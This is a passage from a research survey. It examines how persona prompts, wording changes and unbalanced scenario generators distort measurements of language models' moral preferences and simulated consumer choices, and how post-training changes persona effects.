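Kazuhiro Takemoto's *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) converts the task into text. A program selects the characters and writes two short paragraphs, "Case 1" and "Case 2", that state what the car does, who dies and who survives. Takemoto prompts the model to answer in one word which case is better for autonomous driving. In each scenario the two groups differ on one of the six character attributes, and the other three attributes also vary. Takemoto discards replies that choose neither case and calculates nine AMCEs from the rest.

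Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, applied this method to 52 models, using between 5,000 and 50,000 scenarios for each. They summarised how far a model was from people by its distance

D = √( Σ (aₖ − hₖ)² )

where aₖ is the model's AMCE for attribute k and hₖ is the human one. Larger open-weight models tended to be closer to people. Newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones, and many models gave some principles far more weight than people do.

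D combines a model's preferences with the effects of the prompt. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) used the website's original descriptions instead of Takemoto's and found that GPT-3.5 preferred to spare fewer people, the opposite of Takemoto's result. Llama 2 had answered Takemoto's prompts but refused every prompt in this study. The researchers suspected that asking which case is "better for autonomous driving" had influenced GPT-3.5, but they did not test this.

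### How an unbalanced set creates a preference

Oh and Demberg (2025) found a more serious problem when they repeated the experiment in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They first reproduced Takemoto's results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, then changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. A model that always chooses (B) is ignoring the characters, so its AMCEs should be close to zero, but Llama 2's were large and mostly the reverse of the earlier ones.

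The explanation was in the program that generated the scenarios. Choosing Case 1 spared the larger group in 6,256 of the 8,342 scenarios where the groups differed in size. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore spare the larger group 75% of the time, giving it an AMCE of +0.50 for saving more lives. It would also seem to favour pets, the elderly, men, the fit and people of high status.

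More generally, suppose that a model ignores the characters and chooses Case 1 with probability q, and that Case 1 spares the characters with a given attribute in a share s of the scenarios. The false preference is then

(2q − 1)(2s − 1)

The bias disappears if the model has no habit of choosing one case (q = 0.5) or the scenarios are balanced (s = 0.5). The experimenter can control only the scenarios. Oh and Demberg rewrote the program so that each attribute was equally likely to appear in either case. A model that always answered "Case 1" would now spare the larger group in 4,098 scenarios and the smaller one in 4,263, for an AMCE of −0.02.

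The original program put the pedestrians on the same side of the choice in all 24,831 scenarios that set passengers against pedestrians. The effect of being a passenger or a pedestrian was therefore completely confounded with the effect of position, and collecting more answers could not have separated them.

With the original labels, Llama 2 chose Case 1 in 53% of its valid answers. By the formula, a lean of that size in every scenario would have produced a false preference of only 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03. The imbalance explains the results with "(A)" and "(B)" well, but any large preference under the original labels must have another cause, such as a lean that varied with the content.

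With balanced scenarios, two versions of the open model OLMo had AMCEs near zero for many attributes. They had chosen Case 2 in 96% and 99% of scenarios. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still showed preferences on several attributes, though often not the ones Takemoto had reported.

Oh and Demberg then tested four open models with 16 versions of the prompt that differed in labels, order, punctuation and similar details. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 in 12.6% of scenarios, and the three smaller models did so in 1.3% or fewer. Randomness in how the models sampled their replies would have changed some answers anyway, but it can't explain why Mistral 7B changed 10% of its choices when the labels swapped places and 78% when the two descriptions did. A preference for a position in the text fits this pattern better than the preference for a label that Oh and Demberg propose, because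 a model that always chose "Case 1" would have changed its choice in both tests.

The researchers concluded that the models were incapable of moral reasoning in these dilemmas. They had ruled out one simpler explanation by showing that the larger models reliably spared people when the other option killed nobody. But a model could also change its answer easily because it has a weak preference between two groups. Llama 3.1 70B was steadiest about saving more lives and saving humans over pets, which are two of the strongest preferences among people. Its instability elsewhere may mean that it has no firm preference about, say, fitness, which would still be a good reason not to report one.

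### Fourteen personas and three models

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, added a persona to the start of each prompt. They used fourteen personas in seven contrasting pairs, such as "You are a conservative person" and "You are a progressive person", and instructed the model to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, which are all old models now, answered 10,000 scenarios with each persona and without one.

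For each pair, Kim and colleagues calculated the distance between the two sets of nine AMCEs. They did the same for the corresponding groups of people in the original experiment:

| Pair | People | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older / younger | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Female / male | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Western / Eastern | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Conservative / progressive | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
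| Less / more educated | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Not / very religious | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Higher / lower income | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Kim and colleagues emphasise that the models' decisions shifted more than people's. For politics, the gap in GPT-4o was four times the human one, but GPT-4o differed less than people did by age, gender and culture. It therefore misrepresented the relative importance of these characteristics rather than exaggerating the effect of all of them. Part of the difference between GPT-4o and people on politics may arise because many of the human respondents placed themselves near the political centre, so the human groups may have been less sharply divided than the two prompts.

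GPT-4o's preferences shifted most on social status. The conservative persona favoured people of higher status, while the progressive persona favoured those of lower status, reversing the model's default. No human group reversed any preference. Personas had a smaller effect in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), where GPT-4o judged how far the narrators of everyday moral dilemmas were to blame. Its average without a persona was 2.86, where anything below 3 meant blaming the narrator. Different personas changed the degree of blame, but none moved the average above 3.

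Whatever the persona, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to shift towards sparing pets over humans, the old over the young, men over women, the fit over the overweight and people of high status over those of low status. We would expect all five shifts if a persona merely made the models answer "Case 1" more often in Takemoto's unbalanced scenarios. Kim and colleagues generated their scenarios by his method, so this explanation is worth testing, which would require only the share of "Case 1" answers under each persona. Position bias does not explain the results for GPT-4o's political personas, because a change in it would have shifted preferences on the other attributes as well as on status.

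Llama 2's figures are also weak because it gave a valid answer to only 7% of the prompts with the conservative persona and 6% with the religious one, compared with 93% without a persona. Although the scenarios were random, the ones it answered may not be a random sample. Because a distance can't be negative, noise from small samples also inflates it. If Llama 2 had answered at random under both political personas, with the same numbers of valid answers, sampling noise would have produced a distance of about 0.25, nearly half of the 0.53 in the table.

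### What a persona-by-model comparison separates

Without a persona, GPT-4o's distance from the human average was 0.85, compared with 1.02 for GPT-3.5 and 1.23 for Llama 2. With personas, each compared with the matching human group, GPT-4o's distance ranged from 0.71 (older) to 1.16 (progressive). Changing GPT-4o's persona could therefore change its distance by more than the gap between the closest and furthest models without personas.

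This does not show that persona matters more than the choice of model, because two models can be equally far from the human average in opposite directions. Their distances to that average show only that GPT-4o and Llama 2 are between 0.37 and 2.08 apart, so the distance of 0.48 between GPT-4o's political personas could be larger or smaller than the distance between the models. Calculating the distance between the two models' AMCEs would show which is larger.

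Because the scenarios are random and the prompt template is fixed, we can attribute changes in a single model's answers to the persona text, apart from the problems with position and refusals. Using the same personas on several models shows that a persona's effect depends on the model. For example, the political pair moved GPT-3.5 much further than GPT-4o.

The study cannot show why the models differ, because they came from two companies and differed in size, training data and post-training. Kim and colleagues also ran the GPT models at a temperature of 1 and Llama 2 at 0.4. Temperature controls how random the replies are. If a model would spare the young 60% of the time at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.4 would raise this to about 73%, and the AMCE from 0.20 to 0.47, with no change in the model.

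All three models had also been through post-training. Without their base models for comparison, we can't tell whether the progressive persona's preference for people of low status came from pretraining, which includes a lot of text by and about progressives, or from post-training.

### Newer models

A much larger replication appeared in January 2026. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and about a trillion parameters, nearly all of them released in 2024 or 2025. Distance from human preferences fell with size S roughly as

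D ∝ S^(−0.10)

so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer to people. Size explained half of the variation. Models that reasoned at length before answering were closer still, especially among the smaller ones, while release date made no measurable difference once size was taken into account.

It is less clear what improves with size. The scenarios were generated by the same method as before, so some of the trend may come from larger models having a weaker habit of choosing one case. Balanced scenarios would not fully remove the ambiguity, because a small model that answers at random has AMCEs near zero, far from people's, and would get closer just by answering more consistently. Takemoto acknowledges that larger models may be more consistent without sharing a single set of values. He mostly avoided base models because they often give unreliable replies to conversational prompts. The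 study therefore extends the comparison between assistants to newer models, but it does not vary the persona or separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

### When the choice is not forced

These experiments required every respondent to choose a victim, and people answer differently when they don't have to. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked some participants whether a car should save men or women, and 87.7% chose women. Others could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9% did. When the researchers reworded this third option to say that the car would still decide whom to kill, but without considering gender, 92.6% chose it. The forced choice measured which group people favored when they had to discriminate, although most preferred not to discriminate.

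Language models also tend to avoid the choice if they can. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) asked models to predict whom a particular person would save in a Moral Machine dilemma, then let them either act on the prediction or hand the decision to a human. Six open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Llama 4, handed over 68% to 100% of cases. This doesn't necessarily mean they value lives equally, because a model might hand over a decision when it is unsure of its prediction. Some of these models also handed over most decisions in ordinary tasks, such as approving loans. Still, the results suggest that many models that answer "spare the young" when told to choose would hand over the decision if they could.

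In persona experiments, avoidance is an outcome in its own right, because a persona could make a model far more willing to express a preference between two groups without changing that preference. Researchers who drop the refusals would miss that effect and might mistake it for a change in values.

### A disposition or a remembered answer?

The models' training data almost certainly includes discussion of these dilemmas, because the human results were published in *Nature* and widely discussed. Takemoto plausibly argues that developers are less likely to have trained directly for the intuitions the Moral Machine tests, and a newly generated scenario is unlikely to appear word for word in the training data. A model could still get closer to the human averages by learning them from that data, and larger models generally memorize more of their training data.

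In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested GPT-4o on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save five. His first prompt only named the problem: "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time and usually refused or gave no clear answer. When the prompt described the situation instead of naming it, GPT-4o answered yes every time. When the prompt kept the name but asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered yes 99% of the time.

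If GPT-4o had been repeating a remembered verdict, the name alone should have prompted it. Himmelreich attributes the low figure to safety training, which makes the model cautious when a user asks "Should I…?" The model could still be relying on memory, because the described version is also easy to recognise and yes is the usual textbook answer. Giving the same answer to different wordings doesn't show that a model holds a moral view either. GPT-4o-mini said yes to every version of the trolley problem, including one that swapped the meanings of yes and no.

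A remembered answer is still part of a model's disposition over the prompts tested, but it may not predict the model's behaviour on other prompts. For example, a model that has learned the Moral Machine results may not favour the young when it allocates hospital beds. Researchers could test this by keeping the dilemma's structure while changing the setting and adding attributes that the original never varied. A later section covers direct tests of whether models recognise famous experiments.

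Himmelreich also found by accident that a model's answers may change over time even when the prompt stays the same. GPT-4o answered yes to the original question 30% of the time on March 5, 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, under the same version number. He suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model. A researcher who tested one persona on the first date and another on the second could have mistaken this 16-point drop for a persona effect. Testing the personas in random order throughout data collection prevents that error.

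## Language models as simulated consumers

Market researchers now ask language models conjoint questions, as well as people. These simulated consumers are useful for studying personas because their choices are simple and can often be compared with existing human answers. They also show two problems that affect any persona experiment. Details of the text that no customer would notice can change a model's choice, and changing one stated fact can change what the model infers about facts the prompt leaves out.

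### A choice between two flights

In the main example of Mohammadi's *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024, November 2026 version), a model must choose between two flights by answering with a single letter. Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, while Flight B costs $350 and takes two. Mohammadi used four models with public weights and read the probability of each letter directly, so the results contain no sampling noise.

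Meta's Muse Glimmer chose the cheaper flight with a probability of 0.438. When Mohammadi inserted four zero-width spaces, which are invisible on the screen, the probability rose to 0.531, making the cheaper flight the more likely answer. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, five blank lines lowered the probability from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi picked these two cases as illustrations, so the changes may be larger than usual. But in three of the four models, extra blank lines changed the log odds in all sixteen versions of the flight question.

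Repeating a question, as researchers often do to check an answer, can't show whether the answer depends on the exact text of the prompt. The model calculates its probabilities from that text, so every repetition draws from the same distribution. In a thousand calls, Gemma would choose the cheaper flight about 915 times with the original prompt and about 593 times with the blank lines. Researchers can detect this dependence only by changing the text, because each result would look stable on its own.

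### Dividing the credit between changes

The effects of several changes made together are harder to separate. Raising the price of Flight A by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's log odds of choosing it by 3.25. Mohammadi then made ten edits that kept the question's meaning, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" and commas with semicolons. After these edits, the same price rise lowered the log odds by only 2.50.

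Mohammadi divides the combined change using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a jointly produced total. It adds the pieces one at a time in every possible order and credits each piece with the average change it makes:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n pieces. S is the set of pieces that come before piece i in a given order, and v(S) is the change in log odds, relative to a reference prompt, when the pieces in S are in place.

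We can work through this with two pieces, the price rise and the ten edits taken as a block. Mohammadi's figures imply roughly these values:

| Changes made | Change in log odds | Probability of Flight A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.44 |
| Ten edits | +0.50 | 0.56 |
| Price rise | −3.25 | 0.03 |
| Both | −2.00 | 0.10 |

The price rise contributes −3.25 if it comes first and −2.50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, −2.875. The edits contribute +0.50 if they come first and +1.25 if they come second, so their Shapley value is +0.875. The two values add up to the total of −2.00, but because each is an average, neither matches the contribution in either order.

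The full *edit audit* treats each of the ten edits as a separate piece and the price change as the eleventh, which requires 2¹¹ = 2,048 prompts. For Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B, the edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the sixteen questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit on three quarters of them. This comparison favours the edits because it adds up the sizes of their effects and ignores their directions. In the example above, the sizes add up to 1.16, but the edits together raised the log odds by only 0.50.

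### How much credit goes to the product?

The *word audit* divides a single prompt into its words, line breaks and attribute values, which makes 49 pieces for the flight question. It replaces the words with underscores, then restores the pieces in 1,000 random orders. The two prices and two travel times received 11.2% of the credit for Muse Glimmer's answer, counting credit in either direction. The "B." at the end of the instruction to answer with A or B received the most credit of any piece. Over the sixteen questions, the median share for prices and times ranged from 8.6% in Muse Glimmer to 37.7% in Gemma 4 31B.

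The flights' prices and times clearly affected the models' choices. When one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other, all four models chose it with probability above 0.9. Removing any one price or time from the finished prompt changed Muse Glimmer's log odds by 1.50 to 2.31, several times that value's average credit.

The credit is low partly because a price means little without the words around it. In an example Mohammadi invented, the log odds rise by 2 only when both "costs" and "$200" are present. Each piece then receives a credit of 1, so half the credit goes to "costs", which is the same for both flights. The share also depends on how the researcher divides the prompt. In Qwen 3.8 27B, the median share for prices and times was 19.1% when every word was a separate piece, but 64.7% when everything else counted as one piece.

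The edit audit is easier to interpret than the word audit because every prompt in it is a question a researcher could have asked. Most prompts in the word audit are strings of words and underscores, and a model's responses to them may be weak evidence of how it interprets ordinary questions.

### When "only" stops making a price look small

Sellers write "only $200" to make a price look low. In the original flight question, adding "only" seemed to work on Muse Glimmer, raising the probability of the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Mohammadi then tested the word in all 1,024 versions of the question that the ten edits could produce. It raised the probability in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. The average effect was −0.01 log odds, which is practically zero.

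A researcher who tried one wording could therefore have reported a framing effect, no effect or the reverse effect, depending on the wording. The two Gemma models gave more consistent results, but "only" lowered the probability of the cheaper flight in nearly every version, which would not help a seller either. Persona experiments also need to compare results across wordings, because averaging over wordings, like averaging over scenarios, can hide a change of sign.

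### A large effect with 1% of the credit

Mohammadi also placed a description of the respondent before the question. For Gemma 4 12B, the results were:

| Description | Probability of the cheaper flight | Description's share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.915 | 0% |
| "You are a consumer." | 0.562 | 1.0% |
| Budget-conscious consumer who compares prices | Above 0.999999 | 12.6% |
| The same, plus age, job and travel habits | Above 0.999999 | 8.1% |

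The four-word persona turned a strong preference into an almost even choice but received only 1% of the credit. This can happen because a Shapley value averages over many incomplete prompts, and a persona can have different effects in different prompts. In an invented example, the prompt has two pieces, the persona and the question. Relative to a reference prompt with log odds of zero, the persona alone adds 2.0, the question alone adds 2.4, and both together add 0.4. The persona therefore contributes +2.0 when it is added first and −2.0 when it is added second, which averages to zero credit. Yet adding the persona to a prompt that already contains the question lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.60.

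A persona can also change how the model responds to the rest of the prompt. Adding "You are a consumer" raised the share of the question's credit that went to prices and times from 21.2% to 33.5%. The persona caused this rise, but the audit attributes it to the prices and times.

A statement such as "persona accounts for 1% of the choice" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the pieces, the reference prompt and the scale. Even then, the 1% doesn't measure how much the choice would change without the persona. The other 99% doesn't measure the effect of training either, because the same trained model answers every prompt in the audit.

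### What the model assumes when a price changes

Even when the rest of the wording stays the same, changing a price could also change what the model assumes about details the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to act as a customer in a grocery store. They varied the prices of 40 products from zero to twice the regular price and asked the model to fill in missing details. At higher prices, it tended to report that the customer had paid more last time, that a competing product cost more and that the product would expire later.

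These are sensible guesses, because such things often go together in real shops, but they are a problem for an experiment that is supposed to change only the price. "The price is $12" could mean that an experimenter set the price or that the customer happened to find it at $12. In the notation of causal inference, the researcher wants P(purchase | do(price)), the probability of a purchase when someone sets the price, but the model may give P(purchase | price), the probability when someone observes it.

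An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose these are the chances that a customer buys a pack of cola:

| Price of the cola | Rival costs $8 | Rival costs $12 |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | 60% | 80% |
| $12 | 20% | 60% |

Raising the cola's price from $8 to $12 lowers purchases from 60% to 20% if the rival stays at $8, but leaves them at 60% if the rival also goes up to $12. If the model assumes an $8 rival when the cola costs $8, but a $12 rival in three quarters of its replies when the cola costs $12, purchases at the higher price are 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 50%. The measured fall is then 10 percentage points instead of 40. More calls to the model would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

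To test whether simulated demand was realistic, Gui and Toubia asked each of 1,000 Americans about all 40 products at random prices. People bought less as prices rose. The model's purchases rose at first and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero. The model may have treated a low price as a sign of something wrong with the product, but the comparison can't prove this, because the model may also be bad at predicting how people respond to prices.

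A treatment can change the simulated person too. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model playing a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may start to play a serious athlete. Differences in satisfaction between the coaches could then arise because the model is playing different men, even though both conversations began with the same persona.

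One test of simulated consumers is to ask them about things that the treatment could not change in a real person. In one experiment, simulated users discussed a film with an assistant that was biased for or against it, then answered questions about their race, citizenship and politics. In most models, the distribution of answers depended on the assistant's bias. Finite samples differ somewhat by chance, so a good baseline is the difference between two runs of the same condition.

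### Information equivalence

Survey researchers had found the same problem with people. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018), two versions of a description are *information equivalent* if they lead to the same beliefs about everything in the background. If Bᵢ(z) is what respondent i believes about the background after reading version z, the condition is

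Bᵢ(1) = Bᵢ(0) for every respondent

Even when survey versions are randomly assigned, changing one detail can change what respondents believe about others. Dafoe and colleagues told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and varied whether it was a democracy. They then asked what the country had been like ten years earlier. Respondents who read about a democracy were more likely to think that it had been rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. Any difference in support for attacking the country might have come from those beliefs rather than from democracy itself.

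The researchers compared three remedies. Asking people to think about the situation in general terms did almost nothing. Stating details such as alliances and trade reduced differences in beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about religion or race. The most effective remedy was to put a random event in the story. An officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy, and either the president survived and the country stayed democratic, or the president died and the army took power. Whether the shot was fatal is weak evidence about the country's past, so respondents had less reason to change their beliefs about it.

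This remedy has drawbacks. The result applies to fragile democracies, not to countries like Belgium, and readers may sympathise with a president who survives. People can also draw unexpected inferences from a random event. In another experiment, employees either won or lost a lottery for subsidised childcare, but the two groups still imagined somewhat different employers. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that winners may have assumed that the company offered more places.

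### Adding details or revealing the design

When Gui and Toubia added demographic information to their prompts, the demand curve became more realistic, but other details created new errors. When the prompt for Coca-Cola gave a competing price of $8.26, the simulated customers bought the cola only if it cost that much or less, whereas real shoppers are less attentive to competing prices. A researcher studying people can measure competing prices and adjust for them after people have chosen, but a detail in a prompt can influence the choice itself.

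They also simulated members of a consumer panel, whose traits they and several colleagues had measured for an earlier dataset, and compared the predictions with the panel's answers. With 14 demographic variables, the predicted probability of buying was off by 0.225 on average. Adding a score for how freely each person spent money reduced the error to 0.097, but it rose to 0.193 with 30 variables. They always added the variables in the same order, so the increase may have come from particular variables rather than from their number. Lin and colleagues also found that adding generic facts such as income and education increased the drift in some models, while adding facts relevant to the question usually reduced it.

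As a remedy, Gui and Toubia recommend revealing the experimental design to the model. Their revised prompt explains that the price is random, gives its range and adds that the customer sees only one price. This lowered the error in every model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error fell from 0.532, which is worse than always guessing 50% (never off by more than 0.5), to 0.397. Training the model on the survey answers helped much more, reducing the error to 0.134 with the design hidden and 0.113 with it revealed.

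The revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customer behavior. Some of the improvement may have come from the expert persona rather than from the explanation that the price was random. A two-by-two experiment that varied the role and the explanation separately would show how much each contributed.

Revealing the design can also make the situation less realistic. Researchers usually hide it from human participants so that they respond as they would in an ordinary shop and don't try to give the expected answer. Models can react to this information too. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) adapted the Asch experiment, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer before the participant replies. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt described a routine task, but did so in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named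 the experiment. Two Llama models almost never followed the group in either case, but one did so in 46.2% of trials when the prompt both named the experiment and described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony.

Gui and Toubia's disclosure may be less risky than naming a famous experiment, because the name implies an expected result and a random price does not. The disclosure also makes more sense for predicting people than for studying how a model behaves in a role, because an expert who predicts a customer's choice is no longer playing the customer. A lottery within the story, such as a shop that draws its prices at random, could make the price less informative while keeping the model in the role. Asking the model about its background beliefs would show whether this had worked.

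### A persona that changes unrelated answers

Stating the background facts should at least help when the persona has a clear position on them. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, asked what happens when the persona has no preference. In one example, the model chooses a bright orange or a dull grey phone case for a persona who likes either risk or stability. If the prompt doesn't mention colour, it may be reasonable to guess that someone who likes risk prefers bright colours. If the prompt says the persona has no colour preference, changing the attitude to risk should not affect the choice.

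The researchers tested five open-weight models on 477 such cases, which also included pairings of patience with sound settings. They counted a case as unstable if changing the main trait shifted the unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points. When the prompt stated a preference for one of the options, at most 3.6% of cases were unstable in any model, compared with 37.7% to 76.3% when it stated that the person had no preference. Ren and colleagues call this difference the *neutrality gap*. A model that always chose grey would have passed the test, because the test measured whether the choice shifted, not whether the model chose each colour half the time.

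Most models could correctly report that the person had no preference, but their choices still shifted. Asking a model to repeat its persona therefore doesn't show that the persona is under control. Stating a colour preference doesn't fully solve the problem, because it replaces an indifferent person with one who has a preference. In Qwen3-32B, stating a preference for one end of the unrelated scale also weakened the main trait's intended effect by 18%.

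The spillover can distort the effect the experiment is meant to measure. In a test with 60 investment choices, Ren and colleagues told the models that the person had no colour preference and that the colours of the funds' brochures were random. Changing the persona from cautious to risk-loving raised the probability of choosing the riskier fund by 95.0 points when that fund had the bright brochure, but by only 69.5 points when it had the dull one. Three of the five models produced this gap, while the other two showed little or none. Using both colour pairings equally often balances the colours, but in four of the models the average effect was still more than 10% below the effect without colours.

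To find the cause, the researchers blocked the parts of the network that process the risk description while the model compared the options. This reduced the unwanted shifts by 72% to 88%, but it also nearly eliminated the persona's intended effect on risky choices. The models seem to produce both effects through the same pathway. When the prompt didn't mention colour, the shifts in the post-trained models resembled those in their base models, so the association between risk and colour probably comes at least partly from pretraining.

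## Persona effects measured before and after training

The experiments on dilemmas and purchases mostly varied the prompt. Zhou and colleagues also varied the training stage by giving the same persona prompts to models before and after post-training. We can use their results to ask whether post-training creates a model's responses to personas or changes responses the base model already had.

### One attribute and two checkpoints

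Zhou and colleagues used seven pairs of open-weight models, each consisting of a base model and its post-trained version. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The pairs were OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 from the Allen Institute for AI, three generations of Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama 3.1, and Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute post-trained from the Llama 3.1 base model.

The personas were 287 short statements, such as "You accept moderate risk," covering 57 attributes, including gender, occupation, risk tolerance and sleep quality. Each prompt contained one statement and a question with two possible answers, A and B. The questions asked for an opinion, a decision or a judgement of someone's behaviour. In one, the choice was between joining a neighbourhood clean-up and visiting an exhibition. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so every prompt began with four completed examples,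 two answered A and two answered B.

The persona effect is again the difference in log odds between two persona prompts, which here differ in one attribute. If x is the effect in the base model and y is the effect after training, the *gain* is the multiplier g that connects them:

y ≈ g · x

In an invented example, a model chooses between a risky and a safe option:

| Checkpoint | Cautious persona chooses risk | Risk-taking persona chooses risk | Persona effect (log odds) |
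|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 67% | 0.69 |
| Post-trained model | 20% | 50% | 1.39 |

The persona doubles the odds of choosing the risky option in the base model and quadruples them after training, so the gain, which is the ratio of the log odds ratios, is 1.39 / 0.69 = 2. Both personas also choose the risky option less often after training. That change is a main effect of training, and the gain measures only the interaction between training and persona. A gain of 1 means no interaction on the log-odds scale.

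Researchers can also use a gain to predict answers to a new question. If the risk-taking persona triples the base model's odds of choosing the risky option, relative to the cautious persona, then with a gain of 2 it should multiply those odds by nine after training, because doubling a number's logarithm squares the number. If the trained model chose the risky option 10% of the time with the cautious persona, it should choose it 50% of the time with the risk-taking one.

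### Some effects grew and others shrank

On average, persona effects after training were between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large as in the base model, depending on the pair. They usually kept their direction. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effects for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but the differences between male and female personas shrank for all three question types. Fine-tuning examples that avoid gender stereotypes could have caused the shrinkage, but the experiment did not test for a cause.

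An average gain would hide such differences. But 171 separate gains will always fit the data at least as well as a single one, even if the extra detail is noise. Zhou and colleagues therefore estimated the gains from 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. Their score is

Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

where ŷ is the predicted effect, and the sums use weights that balance the attributes and question types. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting that personas have no effect scores 0. One point is 0.01.

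| Pair | Q² with one gain for all attributes | Improvement with separate gains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 0.62 | 3.10 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.72 | 2.11 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.77 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.79 | −0.02 |

Only the improvements for OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 were statistically significant after the researchers accounted for uncertainty in the gains and for testing seven pairs. Only OLMo-3's remained significant in every check, including those with reversed answer options and questions by a separate writer. Even for OLMo-3, the typical error in predicting how much a persona multiplies the odds fell only modestly, from a factor of 2.87 to 2.75 (1.054 to 1.010 in log odds).

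Post-training can make a model more confident about everything, which multiplies all its log odds by the same number. The test can rule this out as the only change. A single gain already accounts for uniform scaling, so separate gains can improve the predictions only if training changed some persona effects more than others. The Moral Machine comparison between GPT-4o and Llama 2 ran the models at different temperatures and did not control for uniform scaling.

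### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

The developers of OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Tülu 3 also published checkpoints from between the stages of post-training, so Zhou and colleagues could compare supervised fine-tuning with the direct preference optimisation that followed it.

OLMo-3 gives the clearest comparison between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, because the two stages changed its persona effects by similar amounts. After supervised fine-tuning, multiplying all the earlier effects by a single number predicted the new ones with 97% of the squared error that resulted from assuming no change. After preference training, the figure was 27%. The corresponding figures were 64% and 22% for Tülu 3, and 63% and 31% for OLMo-2.

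Preference training mostly amplified the existing pattern of effects, while fine-tuning altered it, but the contrast between 97% and 27% exaggerates this difference. A single gain can improve much on "no change" only if the best gain is far from 1, and the published figures for OLMo-3 imply best gains of about 1.17 for fine-tuning and 1.74 for preference training. A fairer comparison measures the change that scaling cannot explain against the size of the effects at the start of each stage, which gives 88% for fine-tuning and 45% for preference training.

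This difference between supervised fine-tuning and preference training may not hold in general, because supervised fine-tuning always came first and the two stages used different data. Preference training applied directly to a base model might change the pattern as much as supervised fine-tuning did. The final reinforcement learning stage barely changed the persona effects in any of the three models.

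### Gains borrowed from another model

If post-training changed persona effects in much the same way across models, researchers could measure the gains in one model and apply them to others. Zhou and colleagues tested this by using the gains from each pair to predict the effects of training in the other six, making 42 transfers. They kept the target model's own base effects and adjusted the overall size of the transferred gains to fit the target.

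In 40 of the 42 transfers, the borrowed gains predicted worse than a single gain for all attributes, and in 29 of those the difference was statistically significant. Borrowed gains can predict poorly even when they are highly correlated with the model's own gains. Suppose training multiplies two equally large persona effects by 1.1 and 0.9 in one model, and by 0.9 and 1.1 in another. The correlation between the two sets, calculated without subtracting their averages, is 0.98. But using the first set for the second model makes each gain wrong by 0.2, while a single gain of 1 would be wrong by only 0.1.

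The researchers also tried a more flexible method that adjusted the average gain and the differences between gains separately. It could ignore those differences if they didn't help, so it avoided the significant losses, but it typically improved on a single gain by only 0.03 points. For OLMo-3, borrowed gains added 0.19 points on average, compared with 3.10 for its own. Noise in the borrowed gains explained at most 17% of the gap in the earlier transfers that did significantly worse.

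Even though Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 start from the same base weights, neither model's gains significantly improved predictions for the other. This suggests that the pattern of change depends on the particular post-training. It can also depend on the prompt, since changing the wording often made the old gains less useful within the same pair.

### What carried over from pretraining

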